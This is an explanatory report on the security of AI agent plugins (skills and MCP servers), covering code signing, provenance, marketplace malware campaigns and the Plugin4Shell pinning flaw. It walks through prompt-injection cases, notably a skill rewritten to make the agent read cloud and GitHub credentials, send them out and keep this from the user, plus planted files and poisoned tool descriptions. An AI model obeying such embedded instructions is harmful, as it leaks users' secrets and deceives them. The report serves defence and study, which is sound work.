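# Code signing, sandboxing and behavioural attestation for AI agent plugins

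## What agent plugins are and why installing one is risky

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It reads and writes files, runs commands, calls online services, and uses each result to choose its next step. A person runs an agent in a program called a client, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the personal assistant OpenClaw. A plugin is any add-on that extends an agent. Users find plugins in marketplaces, which are catalogues where almost anyone can publish.

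A plugin may be a single skill, a single MCP server, or a bundle of both. A skill is a folder containing instructions for the agent in a file named SKILL.md, often with scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. The server can be a local process that the client starts on the user's computer, or a remote service on someone else's.

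### A small plugin, file by file

Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, uses the example of a deployment assistant, a plugin that helps an engineer release new versions of a service:

| File or folder | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `plugin.json` | the manifest, which names the plugin |
| `skills/deploy-service/SKILL.md` | the written instructions for the agent |
| `skills/deploy-service/scripts/` | small programs that the instructions tell the agent to run |
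| `skills/deploy-service/references/` | background documents that the agent can look up |
| `mcp.json` | the list of servers, with a command to launch for a local server and an address for a remote one |
| `com.example.client/hooks/` | extras for one particular client, which other clients ignore |

Hooks are commands that the client runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. A short SKILL.md for this plugin might read:

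```
---
name: deploy-service
description: Release a service and roll it back if it fails.
---
Run scripts/check_health.sh before every release.
If it reports an error, stop and ask the user.
Otherwise start the release with the deployment server's tools.
```

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads skills in stages. At startup, only the name and description of each installed skill enter the model's prompt. If the model judges from a description that a skill fits the user's request, it reads the body of SKILL.md, and it opens further files only if the body refers to them. When the model runs a bundled script, only the output enters its context, so it acts on the result without having seen the code that produced it.

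### What Agent Plugins 1.0 fixes and what it leaves open

Until recently each client required its own wrapper around these parts, so a publisher who wanted to reach several clients kept several copies of the same skill and server. Agent Plugins 1.0 is an open specification intended to end this duplication. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) announced that a committee from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel had published the specification on 6 August 2026, and that Google had joined the same day. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, pointed out that Anthropic was on neither the committee nor the client list. The standard is therefore not yet universal, and Apache Magpie, a project that ships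 its skills with several manifests, noted in August 2026 that no single manifest works in every client.

The specification fixes the layout shown above. Skills go under skills/ and servers in mcp.json, and a broken component must not stop the client from loading the others. The manifest may have ten top-level fields, of which only two are mandatory: the plugin's name and an identifier for the version of the specification. There is an optional author field, but a client checks only that it contains text, so anyone can type any name into it. None of the ten fields holds a list of permissions, a signature or a fingerprint of the files. A publisher who adds a "permissions" field at the top level achieves nothing, because clients must report unknown fields and ignore them. (A client may define such a field in its own reserved part of the manifest, where it binds that client alone.)

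Clients must refuse any package path that leads outside the plugin's folder, but this rule only restricts where the client looks for the plugin's own files. It does not limit what a server does once it is running.

Everything else is left to the client. Kirschner lists registries, installation and updates; permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing; and publisher identity, provenance and signatures. Hou and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users, which is reasonable for a packaging format. GitHub has filled part of the gap. According to its *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, company administrators can block particular plugins or restrict installation to approved marketplaces. But a package that is strictly controlled in one client can still run without any controls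 in another.

### Whose access each step uses

The author creates the deployment assistant on their computer, under their accounts. They have complete control over its instructions and scripts, and so does anyone who steals their password.

In February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, according to the security company Snyk (2026). Claude Code plugins are usually distributed from a code repository, so anyone who can write to its main branch can publish. Red Hat, the Linux company, built its August 2026 guide *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* around that fact.

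If a skill is reviewed at all, the review runs on the marketplace's machines or a security firm's. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub and skills.sh each run three scanners, automated tools that inspect a skill and return a verdict, while SkillsMP and skills.rest run none. A scanner's warnings are also less useful when it flags too many skills, and one of ClawHub's scanners advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has examined.

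When installing a skill, the user approves a description, perhaps after reading SKILL.md, but grants much wider authority. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the difference using sets. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be every action open to the agent (file operations, network calls, launching programs) and $\mathcal{D}$ the actions that the skill declares. The user consents to $\mathcal{D}$ but grants $\mathcal{A}$ for all later sessions, so every installed skill can also take the undeclared actions, $\mathcal{A} \setminus \mathcal{D}$. They call this the consent gap and report that in December 2025 security researchers used it to run live ransomware through a skill, with no prompt after the first approval.

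An update lets the publisher change a plugin that the user has already approved. Red Hat found that Claude Code's plugin system offered neither version pinning nor a content hash, so a user who reran the install command received whatever was on the default branch at that moment. A content hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single byte gives a different result. A client that had stored the digest of the approved version could detect that the new version differed, but not whether the change was a bug fix or a backdoor.

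A plugin's hooks, scripts and local servers normally run with the user's access to files, saved passwords and the network. A remote server runs on its operator's machine and receives only what the agent sends it, but its replies enter the agent's context, and the operator can change them without changing the published package. The instructions in SKILL.md take effect through the agent and whatever it can access, including any mail or chat account the user has logged it into.

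These are only defaults. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, where file and network isolation is optional. The skill format does not require clients to provide isolation.

### Two payloads: code and instructions

A conventional software package can do harm only through its code, but an agent plugin can also do harm through instructions that a model follows.

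Red Hat's guide illustrates the second with two versions of a skill that checks a project's configuration. The harmless version has the agent read one settings file and report missing entries. The altered version adds a few sentences in the same helpful tone, instructing the agent to first read the files holding the user's Amazon cloud and GitHub credentials, supposedly for accurate detection, then include their contents in a request to a telemetry address and not bother the user with this step. The altered version contains no malicious program for a code checker to find.

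This is a case of prompt injection, text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. In the more familiar, indirect form, the text arrives from outside. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benign travel skill that takes a city name as input. An attacker plants a shell command in the destination field of content that the agent will process. The agent copies the field into the command line that starts the skill, and the shell executes the attacker's command before the skill begins.

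Databases once had a similar problem and largely solved it by sending the query and the values separately, so that a value can never become part of the query. A language model, however, receives everything as one stream of text. Skills are harder still to secure because the agent is supposed to follow the entire file. A hostile line in SKILL.md is therefore not strictly "data", though researchers still call it prompt injection. All the malicious skills that Snyk confirmed contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection.

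### ClawHavoc

The best-documented campaign so far is ClawHavoc. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single operation, which it named ClawHavoc (*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). Underhill (2026) covered the result on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*.

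The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch users who mistyped it. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, which contained instructions for getting the malware because the skill did not include it. For Windows users, the instructions were to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not inspect, and run the program inside. For Mac users, they were to paste a command into the terminal. That command decoded a hidden line, which downloaded a script, which then downloaded Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of crypto wallet.

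The six remaining skills worked differently. Two contained a working market-search tool with a backdoor around line 180 that opened during normal use. Another, supposedly for weather, sent the agent's configuration file, which contained secrets, to an outside address.

### How many plugins are malicious?

Published figures run from 0.16% to about 20%. They differ in marketplace, date and definition, and several are not rates at all.

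The high estimates of the share of malicious skills come from ClawHub in early 2026. On 16 February Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, but the marketplace had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen from 12% to below 8%. The security firm Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it had analysed in early February were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. In March, Cisco reported over 800 malicious skills, or "roughly 20%" of the registry, as quoted in *SKILLLITE* (2026). That percentage implies a marketplace of some 4,000 skills, which does not match either of Koi's totals. *ClawdPwned*, a conference abstract, reports only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 on ClawHub. It does not date its snapshot, but the number of skills suggests that it was taken around the time of Koi's first audit.

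Broader surveys found malicious skills to be far less common. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index public code repositories. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The team ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials, monitored its behaviour, and manually reviewed the 762 that triggered an alarm. They confirmed 157 as malicious, based on both harmful behaviour and signs of intentional abuse. *MalSkills* (March 2026) covers about 150,000 skills on seven registries. A detector flagged 620 of them, and manual review confirmed 400.

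| Count | Date | Skills examined | Malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 (skills.rest, SkillsMP) | 157 (0.16%) | behaviour observed, then manual review |
| Koi, first audit | early February 2026 | 2,857 (all of ClawHub) | 341 (11.9%) | Koi's own validation |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | 3,984 (ClawHub, skills.sh) | 76 | manual confirmation of some flagged skills |
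| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 (ClawHub) | 824 (under 8%) | continued scanning |
| *ClawdPwned* | not stated | 2,556 (ClawHub) | 49 (1.9%) | "likely malicious" |
| *MalSkills* | March 2026 | about 150,000 (seven registries) | 400 (0.27%) | detector, then manual review |

According to Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the 76 came from a historical copy of ClawHub, and the team had no time to review everything its detectors had flagged. The 76 is therefore a minimum, which is why Snyk's row has no percentage.

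Copies inflate most of these numbers. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Yang and colleagues took 703 malicious ClawHub skills from another study and removed duplicates by comparing file fingerprints, which left 193. They then checked the labels by hand and upheld 148. They upheld 95 of Liu and colleagues' 157, so the two teams disagreed about roughly two in five of those cases.

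These rates count listings, not installations, so none of them gives the chance that a user installs something malicious. Snyk overlooks this difference when it tells anyone who installed a skill in the past month that there is a 13% chance it has a critical flaw. Its own critical-level detectors found nothing in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. A low share of malicious listings can still cause a lot of harm. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it.

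### Vulnerable is not the same as malicious

A malicious plugin's author means to harm the user, whereas a vulnerable plugin contains a mistake that someone else can exploit. Headlines often confuse the two. Snyk counted 1,467 skills with at least one security flaw, including carelessly published passwords, but its title announced "1467 malicious payloads". Snyk's table shows prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, but the title put it at 36% of skills.

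Yang and colleagues classify skills by intent and, separately, by potential harm. A skill is malicious if its intent is clearly hostile, and suspicious if its intent can't be determined. A skill with a legitimate purpose is risky if it can still do damage, and benign otherwise.

Li, Guo and colleagues measured only unintentional flaws, across all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, of which 44.3% contained executable code. Among skills whose outside software libraries they could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. In only 3.0% of the affected skills, the agent's input reached the faulty function, where an attacker might exploit it. Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but much more dangerous. The team confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could run as a command, and it successfully exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws it tried in a test environment.

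### Five properties of safer distribution

The weak points in a plugin's life suggest five properties that a safer system of distribution would have.

1. A known publisher. The user can establish who released the plugin, and an impostor cannot release one under the same identity. The free-text author field in the manifest provides nothing of the kind.
2. Unchanged bytes. The files that the client runs are the ones that the publisher released and that a reviewer, if there was one, examined.
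3. Bounded powers. The plugin can reach the files, network hosts and programs that its task requires and no others, which in the notation above means shrinking $\mathcal{A}$ towards $\mathcal{D}$.
4. Checked behaviour. Someone other than the publisher has examined what the plugin does, its written instructions included, and answers for the finding.
5. Fast withdrawal. Once people know that a plugin is malicious, it disappears from the marketplace and also stops working where it is already installed. Eight of the malicious skills that Snyk confirmed were still on ClawHub when the company published its study, and deleting a listing does nothing about the copies on users' machines.

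## What a code signature proves

Code signing is the usual way to establish who published a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. The publisher creates two linked keys and signs data with the secret private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key approved particular bytes, but not who that holder is or whether the bytes are harmless.

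### Signing a folder

A skill's instructions, scripts and reference files all matter, so a signature on one file is not enough. AI models also consist of many files, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that signs them as one unit. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.) NVIDIA, the chip maker, has adopted the same format for the skills it publishes. It works like this:

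1. The signing tool computes the digest of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the digests into a list, each next to the path of its file. This list is also called a manifest, though it is unrelated to `plugin.json`.
3. It signs the list with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the list and the signature in one separate file, which travels with the folder. The skill's own files stay as they were.
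5. On the user's side, a verifier checks the signature against a public key that the user trusts. It then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the list.

In symbols, let the folder $F$ hold files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and let $H$ be the digest function. The list is

$$M(F) = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}$$

and the signature is $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M(F))$, where $sk$ is the private key. A user who receives a folder $F'$ should accept it only if $\sigma$ is valid for $M(F)$ under the public key and $M(F') = M(F)$. To slip in a different file, a forger would have to find one with the same digest, and for SHA-256 no known method does materially better than about $2^{256}$ attempts.

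Take the skill from the deployment assistant, cut down to three files:

```
SKILL.md                   d1
scripts/check_health.sh    d2
references/rollback.md     d3
```

If an attacker changes one byte of `check_health.sh`, the verifier computes a digest other than d2 and rejects the folder. The attacker could write the new digest into the list, but then the list's signature would no longer verify, and making a new one requires the private key.

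Now suppose the attacker leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth, `references/urgent-notes.md`. Every signed file still matches, so a verifier that checks only the listed files accepts the folder. A verifier that also requires the folder to contain no unlisted files rejects it.

| Folder on disk | Strict verification | With `--ignore-unsigned-files` |
|---|---|---|
| the three signed files | passes | passes |
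| one byte changed | fails | fails |
| one signed file missing | fails | fails |
| a fourth file added | fails | passes |

### NVIDIA's signed skills

The option in the right-hand column is NVIDIA's `--ignore-unsigned-files`. NVIDIA's documentation, *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, says strict verification "should fail" when someone adds unsigned files after signing, and that the option is for organisations that permit such files on purpose. But both verification commands in NVIDIA's launch post for its "verified" skills include the option. It relaxes the condition $M(F') = M(F)$ to $M(F) \subseteq M(F')$, so a developer who copies either command will get a successful result even if someone has planted a file in the folder.

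An extra file might not matter much to a conventional program, because a program that loads named files never opens it. But an agent decides what to read as it runs. If SKILL.md tells it to consult the references folder, it may well list that folder and read the planted file too, and any instructions there can redirect it. Scripts can also pick up added files. When running a script, Python looks for imported modules in the script's folder before the standard library. An attacker who adds a file named `json.py` next to a signed script that imports the standard `json` module can therefore run their own code without changing any signed byte. To add the file, the attacker needs a tampered mirror, a repackaged download, or another plugin already running with the user's access.

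There are ordinary reasons to tolerate extra files. Version control creates its own folder, and some reports are only produced after signing. IBM takes a narrower approach for its signed models, and its command for the same tool lists just two exceptions by name, `.git` and `.gitattributes`. In December 2025 a contributor, ralphbean (2025), proposed that the tool exclude signature files and a file named `claims.jsonl` from the signature by default, so that further attestations could be added without breaking it. That is sensible for a model, but in a skill folder an agent could read the unsigned `claims.jsonl` like any other file.

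NVIDIA's pipeline has two other gaps. First, according to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, the company's SkillSpector scanner checks only part of a skill's folder before signing, excluding the "artifact and evaluation trees", but the signature covers the whole folder by default. A verified skill can therefore contain signed files that SkillSpector never scanned. Second, NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An intruder in control of that repository could replace the skill, signature and certificate together. The check would then succeed for a first-time user, though it would fail for someone using a certificate saved earlier. Operating systems avoid this problem by including their trusted certificates with the system. NVIDIA describes its signing as a public experiment.

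### Whose key is it?

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The organisation that issues it, a certificate authority, is supposed to check the name first. Certificates usually form a chain, in which a root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the publisher's. The verifier follows the chain up to a root it already trusts, checking each certificate's signature and expiry date and whether its issuer has revoked it. This lets the verifier check thousands of publishers using one stored root, but a mistake by any authority in the chain can let an impostor obtain a valid certificate.

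Code signing usually requires the publisher to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service under the OpenSSF, removes that burden with what it calls keyless signing. The signing tool creates a fresh key pair and asks the publisher to log in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that names the account and expires after about ten minutes. The tool signs the files, records the event in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, and discards the private key. The log entry is evidence that the files were signed while the certificate was valid.

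The verifier has to specify which account and login provider it expects, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* do. If it accepts any account, the check is nearly useless, because anyone can open one. Keyless signing also doesn't help when a thief takes over the publisher's account, because the thief can then sign as the publisher. The publisher can discover the theft by watching the public log for signatures they did not make. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the verifier that NVIDIA recommends, tells signers to monitor the log but describes the tool for doing so as still in development. The package's developers also classified it as alpha software.

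Most users see a plugin's name in a marketplace, but never the key or account behind it. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security examined all 1,508 plugins then on ClawHub. Of these, 557 had scoped names of the form @owner/name, where the first part is supposed to identify the publisher. Intentionally or not, 23 of them used @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ although they belonged to unrelated accounts. One was named @openclaw/security-gate. All 23 could execute code, but Manifold read all 23 and found nothing malicious, so the case shows a weakness that an attacker could have used rather than an attack.

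ClawHub's own rules forbid such names. OpenClaw's *Publishing* gives @openclaw/dronzer as an example of a package that only the @openclaw owner can release. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* traces the problem to packages already on the registry, for which ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes. The rightful owner of a name can now file a claim with public evidence, such as a domain, a project's release history or another proof that OpenClaw accepts.

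Signatures alone would not have stopped unrelated accounts from publishing the 23 plugins under @openclaw/. Each account could have signed its plugin with its own key, and the signature check would have passed. The fault was in the registry's link between a name and its owner. A client that had stored OpenClaw's actual key, and required a signature from that key for anything under @openclaw/, would have rejected all 23.

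### How the package was built

A user may trust a publisher's source code, but they install a package that somebody built from it. A provenance attestation is a signed record of how that package was built. The usual format is in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject (file names and their digests), a type, and a body whose content depends on the type. In provenance that follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the body identifies the source repository and commit, the build instructions, and the service that ran them.

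What matters is who signs it. Under the current SLSA scheme, the first build level only requires that provenance exists. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, so that the publisher cannot simply type in a repository of their choice. At the third, the service also isolates each build, and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. (Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, refers to four levels, as in the original version of SLSA.)

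An OpenSSF signature over a skill is also an in-toto statement. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that signatures, provenance and component lists can all use the same format and outer wrapper. This makes tools easier to build, but it also means that two nearly identical files can support very different claims. NVIDIA's launch post discusses its signature under a heading about "verifiable provenance", although the signature only records which files NVIDIA approved and contains no build information.

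For a skill made of text files, building amounts to copying, so provenance mainly helps a reviewer find the exact commit. Provenance is more useful for a local MCP server that ships as compiled or compressed code, which few people can read. It also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen upload password, because they cannot obtain provenance naming a repository they cannot write to. But if they get a malicious change into the repository itself, the build service will still correctly record that it built the package from there.

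| Claim | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This publisher released it | a signature, plus a reliable link from the key or account to a name | a stolen key, a stolen account, a misleading name |
| The bytes are unchanged | a signature over every file, verified strictly | harmful content that was there when the publisher signed |
| It came from this source by this process | provenance signed by the build service | malicious source code |
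| It is safe | none of the above | |

People who build signing systems tend to say explicitly that a signature does not prove code is safe. NVIDIA's documentation includes the sentence "Signing does not prove a skill is safe", and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares trusting a signed skill to believing that a signed program must be free of malware.

The ClawHavoc operation could have signed every one of its skills, because a keyless signature requires only a GitHub account, which ClawHub's publishers needed anyway. The signature would typically have covered only the instructions for downloading the malware, and those instructions would have passed verification. Signing would have had one real benefit. If the operation had reused an account, the marketplace could have found and withdrawn everything from that signer at once. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, which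 requires little beyond ClawHub's one-week wait.

### Signed malware on Windows

Supporters of signing can reply that a commercial certificate is harder to get than a GitHub account. Windows has used such certificates for decades, and two studies examined how criminals got around them. One of them, *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017), analysed 325 signed malware samples and found that 189 had valid signatures. Most of the certificates involved belonged to legitimate developers whose keys had been stolen, while criminals obtained others by impersonating real companies.

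The remaining 136 samples had signatures that did not match the file, often because someone had copied them from a legitimate program. Any correct verifier rejects such a file, but the researchers found that some antivirus products stopped detecting known malware once it carried a copied signature. Those products apparently treated the presence of a signature as evidence that the file was safe, without checking that the signature was valid.

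*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) found that certificate authorities took an average of 171 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it had appeared. Revocation also often failed to work as intended. Windows still trusts signatures timestamped before the revocation date, because otherwise an honest developer's old releases would all stop working. If the authority sets that date too late, some of the malware keeps a valid signature.

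Both studies started from cases of abuse, so they cannot show how many attackers gave up because a certificate was too hard to get. They refute the claim that signing keeps all malware out, but it may still keep some out. It is less likely to do so for plugins than it was for Windows software, because no marketplace considered here asks individual publishers for anything like a company's registration papers.

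The rules have since become stricter. In June 2023 the industry body that sets them began requiring publishers to keep the private keys of commercial code-signing certificates in dedicated hardware, which makes the keys much harder to copy. Since March 2026, new certificates may last no longer than 460 days. Neither rule stops an applicant from getting a certificate under a false identity, or an intruder from using a hacked build machine to send files to the hardware for signing. Very short lifetimes don't prevent abuse either. In March 2025 the news site BleepingComputer reported malware signed with certificates from Microsoft's signing service that were valid for only three days. Because of the timestamps described above, the signatures remained valid after the certificates expired.

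### What marketplaces and clients check

Mandatory signing is still rare for agent plugins. Bhardwaj found in early 2026 that OpenClaw's marketplace required no signature, no formal review and no declaration of capabilities. OpenClaw now has a command for verifying ClawHub skills, but according to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a missing signature is only "informational" unless ClawHub changes its policy. The verdict comes from ClawHub's server. The command sensibly links to the exact source commit only if ClawHub has resolved the source itself, not if the publisher merely declared it. However, skills from official publishers skip the trust prompt that community skills must pass, which is a weakness because a thief who takes over an official account faces one fewer obstacle than a newcomer does.

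ClawHub also offers trusted publishing for packages, which works much like keyless signing. After a first manual release, the package's manager registers a GitHub repository and a workflow file, and ClawHub accepts releases from that workflow without a stored long-lived token. But releases triggered by a version tag still need the token, so an attacker could still steal it from those projects.

When the official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, publishers had to prove control of a GitHub account or internet domain to publish under a name derived from it. An entry for an MCP bundle, an archive containing a local server, had to include a SHA-256 digest, but the registry left clients to compare it with the download. The bundle tools could also sign bundles, but signing was optional and publishers could issue their own certificates. Microsoft went further when it announced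 MCP support for Windows in May 2025, listing code signing among its mandatory requirements for servers so that it could trace and revoke them. Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves signatures to each client. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), the Red Hat guide, concludes that the Claude Code ecosystem gives users very few guarantees.

None of these checks covers the replies of a remote MCP server, because there is no package to sign. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the tool definitions that such a server sends to the agent. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and has no official standing. The tool's author combines its name, description, input format and, optionally, the address it should come from, converts this data to a fixed form, then computes a digest and signs the definition. The conversion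 is needed because two programming languages can write the same data as different bytes (1.0 in one, 1 in another). The description must be included because attackers usually hide instructions for the agent there. A client can store the digest and react if it changes.

The draft has five trust levels, from no verification up to a security audit with live revocation checks. It is unclear about the second, L1. One passage grants L1 to an identity signed by any authority, while another demotes every identity that does not lead back to a root the client trusts. More fundamentally, the signature covers the tool's definition but not the program behind it, so an operator can change what `read_file` does on the server without changing its name, description or input format. Sharif acknowledges that a malicious operator can also sign a poisoned definition with a valid key.

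### What signing costs

The price of a certificate is the smallest part of the burden of signing. Commercial certificates typically cost a few hundred dollars a year. Sigstore is free, but it permanently records the account name, often an email address, in a public log. Managing a key is harder, because a publisher who keeps their own must protect it from theft and loss and plan how to replace it. The OpenSSF tool supports hardware devices for this, but someone has to buy them, store them and connect them to the build system, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer with one small skill.

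Signing also has to come last, because any later edit, even a spelling correction in SKILL.md, invalidates the signature. In NVIDIA's process, the publisher scans the skill, deals with the findings, completes a document describing the skill and only then signs. Platforms can cause the same problem by altering packages after release. ClawHub can add a generated summary to an installed skill, which changes its fingerprint, so OpenClaw had to decide not to reject skills for that reason.

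A signature protects users only if someone verifies it. To check one of NVIDIA's skills, a user must install a separate Python package, download a certificate and run a command with several arguments. Kapner observes that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source, so few are likely to do this by hand. The client has to do the check automatically, and clients can get it wrong too. OpenClaw's documentation describes package digests that its client can use to verify downloads, but according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data for either the archive or the files inside it. A researcher at Tencent reported the flaw, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.8.

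## How a plugin changes after it was reviewed

A reviewer examines a plugin at one moment, and an agent uses it at a later one. Security researchers call the resulting weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose a reviewer approves the folder $F_0$. On day $t$ the agent runs the folder $F_t$ and also loads outside material $E_t$, such as web pages, downloaded programs and replies from remote servers. The reviewer's verdict still holds only if

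$$F_t = F_0 \quad \text{and} \quad E_t = E_0$$

A client can check the plugin's folder by comparing digests, but it usually can't check material hosted elsewhere. The package contains only an address for that material, and whoever controls the address decides what it returns.

### Bad updates from the publisher

In September 2025, a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, began sending copies of its users' email to its publisher. The package, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server for sending mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to Koi, which discovered the problem, fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an outside address. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists the same version. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server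 on npm. Koi reports that the publisher had copied Postmark's real code from GitHub.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, whereas Koi describes a tool that people had relied on for months. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the fifteen clean versions covered two days and were probably preparation for the attack. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use by about 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each. Koi calls this guesswork, and ThaiCERT's dates would weaken it further, because a package less than two weeks old has no settled weekly download rate.

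A code signature would not have helped, since the same publisher released the clean and the malicious versions and could have signed both.

A campaign in July 2026 used the same tactic with skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account that copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike name on 2 July. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, Vercel's registry, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the account added a setup document in seven places, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the setup document only if Paperclip needed installing or starting, so anyone who reread only those files would have missed the change.

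The figure of 1.7 million installations that Li, Wu and colleagues cite for this campaign comes from the registry's counters. It combines installs of several skills from one repository, including repeat installs and those made while the skills were still clean. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected. It had a commercial interest in the subject, as Zenity launched a skill-analysis service alongside the research (Zenity, 2026).

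### New owners of a repository

A plugin can also turn malicious without its original author doing anything wrong. An attacker may steal the author's password, or the author may hand the project to someone else. If an author renames their account, a stranger may be able to register the old name, which marketplace entries still point to. Whoever takes over gains the plugin's reputation and existing users.

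AIR, which sells plugin security products, calls its research on such takeovers SkillJacking. In *Plugin4Shell*, AIR says new owners hijacked 925 skills that were already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* says both that AIR demonstrated the takeovers and that AIR found them, so the figures don't establish how many skills criminals had taken.

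Signing would expose a takeover if the original author kept the key outside the repository, because the new owner could not sign with it. But the new owner could acquire a signing identity tied to the repository along with the repository itself, so signing might not expose the takeover in that case.

### Plugin4Shell

Version pins are the usual protection against both bad updates and takeovers. A marketplace's catalogue can list each plugin with the exact commit that a reviewer approved. The commit's name is a 40-character fingerprint that Git, the version control program, computes from the saved files and their history. The client should install that commit whatever the repository's owner does later. (Red Hat's finding that Claude Code users receive whatever is on the default branch applies to catalogue entries without a pin.)

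In May 2026 AIR discovered that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. AIR told the four vendors in June and published the flaw on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell. Git lets a repository's owner give a branch a name that looks exactly like a commit's fingerprint. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git then uses the branch instead of the commit, so a client could install different code and still report the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a similar ambiguity at another step.

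The repair is to check the result as well as the request:

```
check out the pinned commit
actual = identify the commit now in the working folder
if actual is not the pinned commit: stop and install nothing
```

An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository and, for three of the clients, a code host that allows such branch names. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, but GitHub does not. Gemini CLI's version of the flaw does not depend on the host allowing them. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a pin to a newly reviewed version, the client repeats the faulty checkout without the user doing anything.

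AIR exaggerates when it calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, because in April OpenClaw had already fixed its own failure to verify plugin downloads.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on 6 October, compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages as of 27 September:

| Client | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
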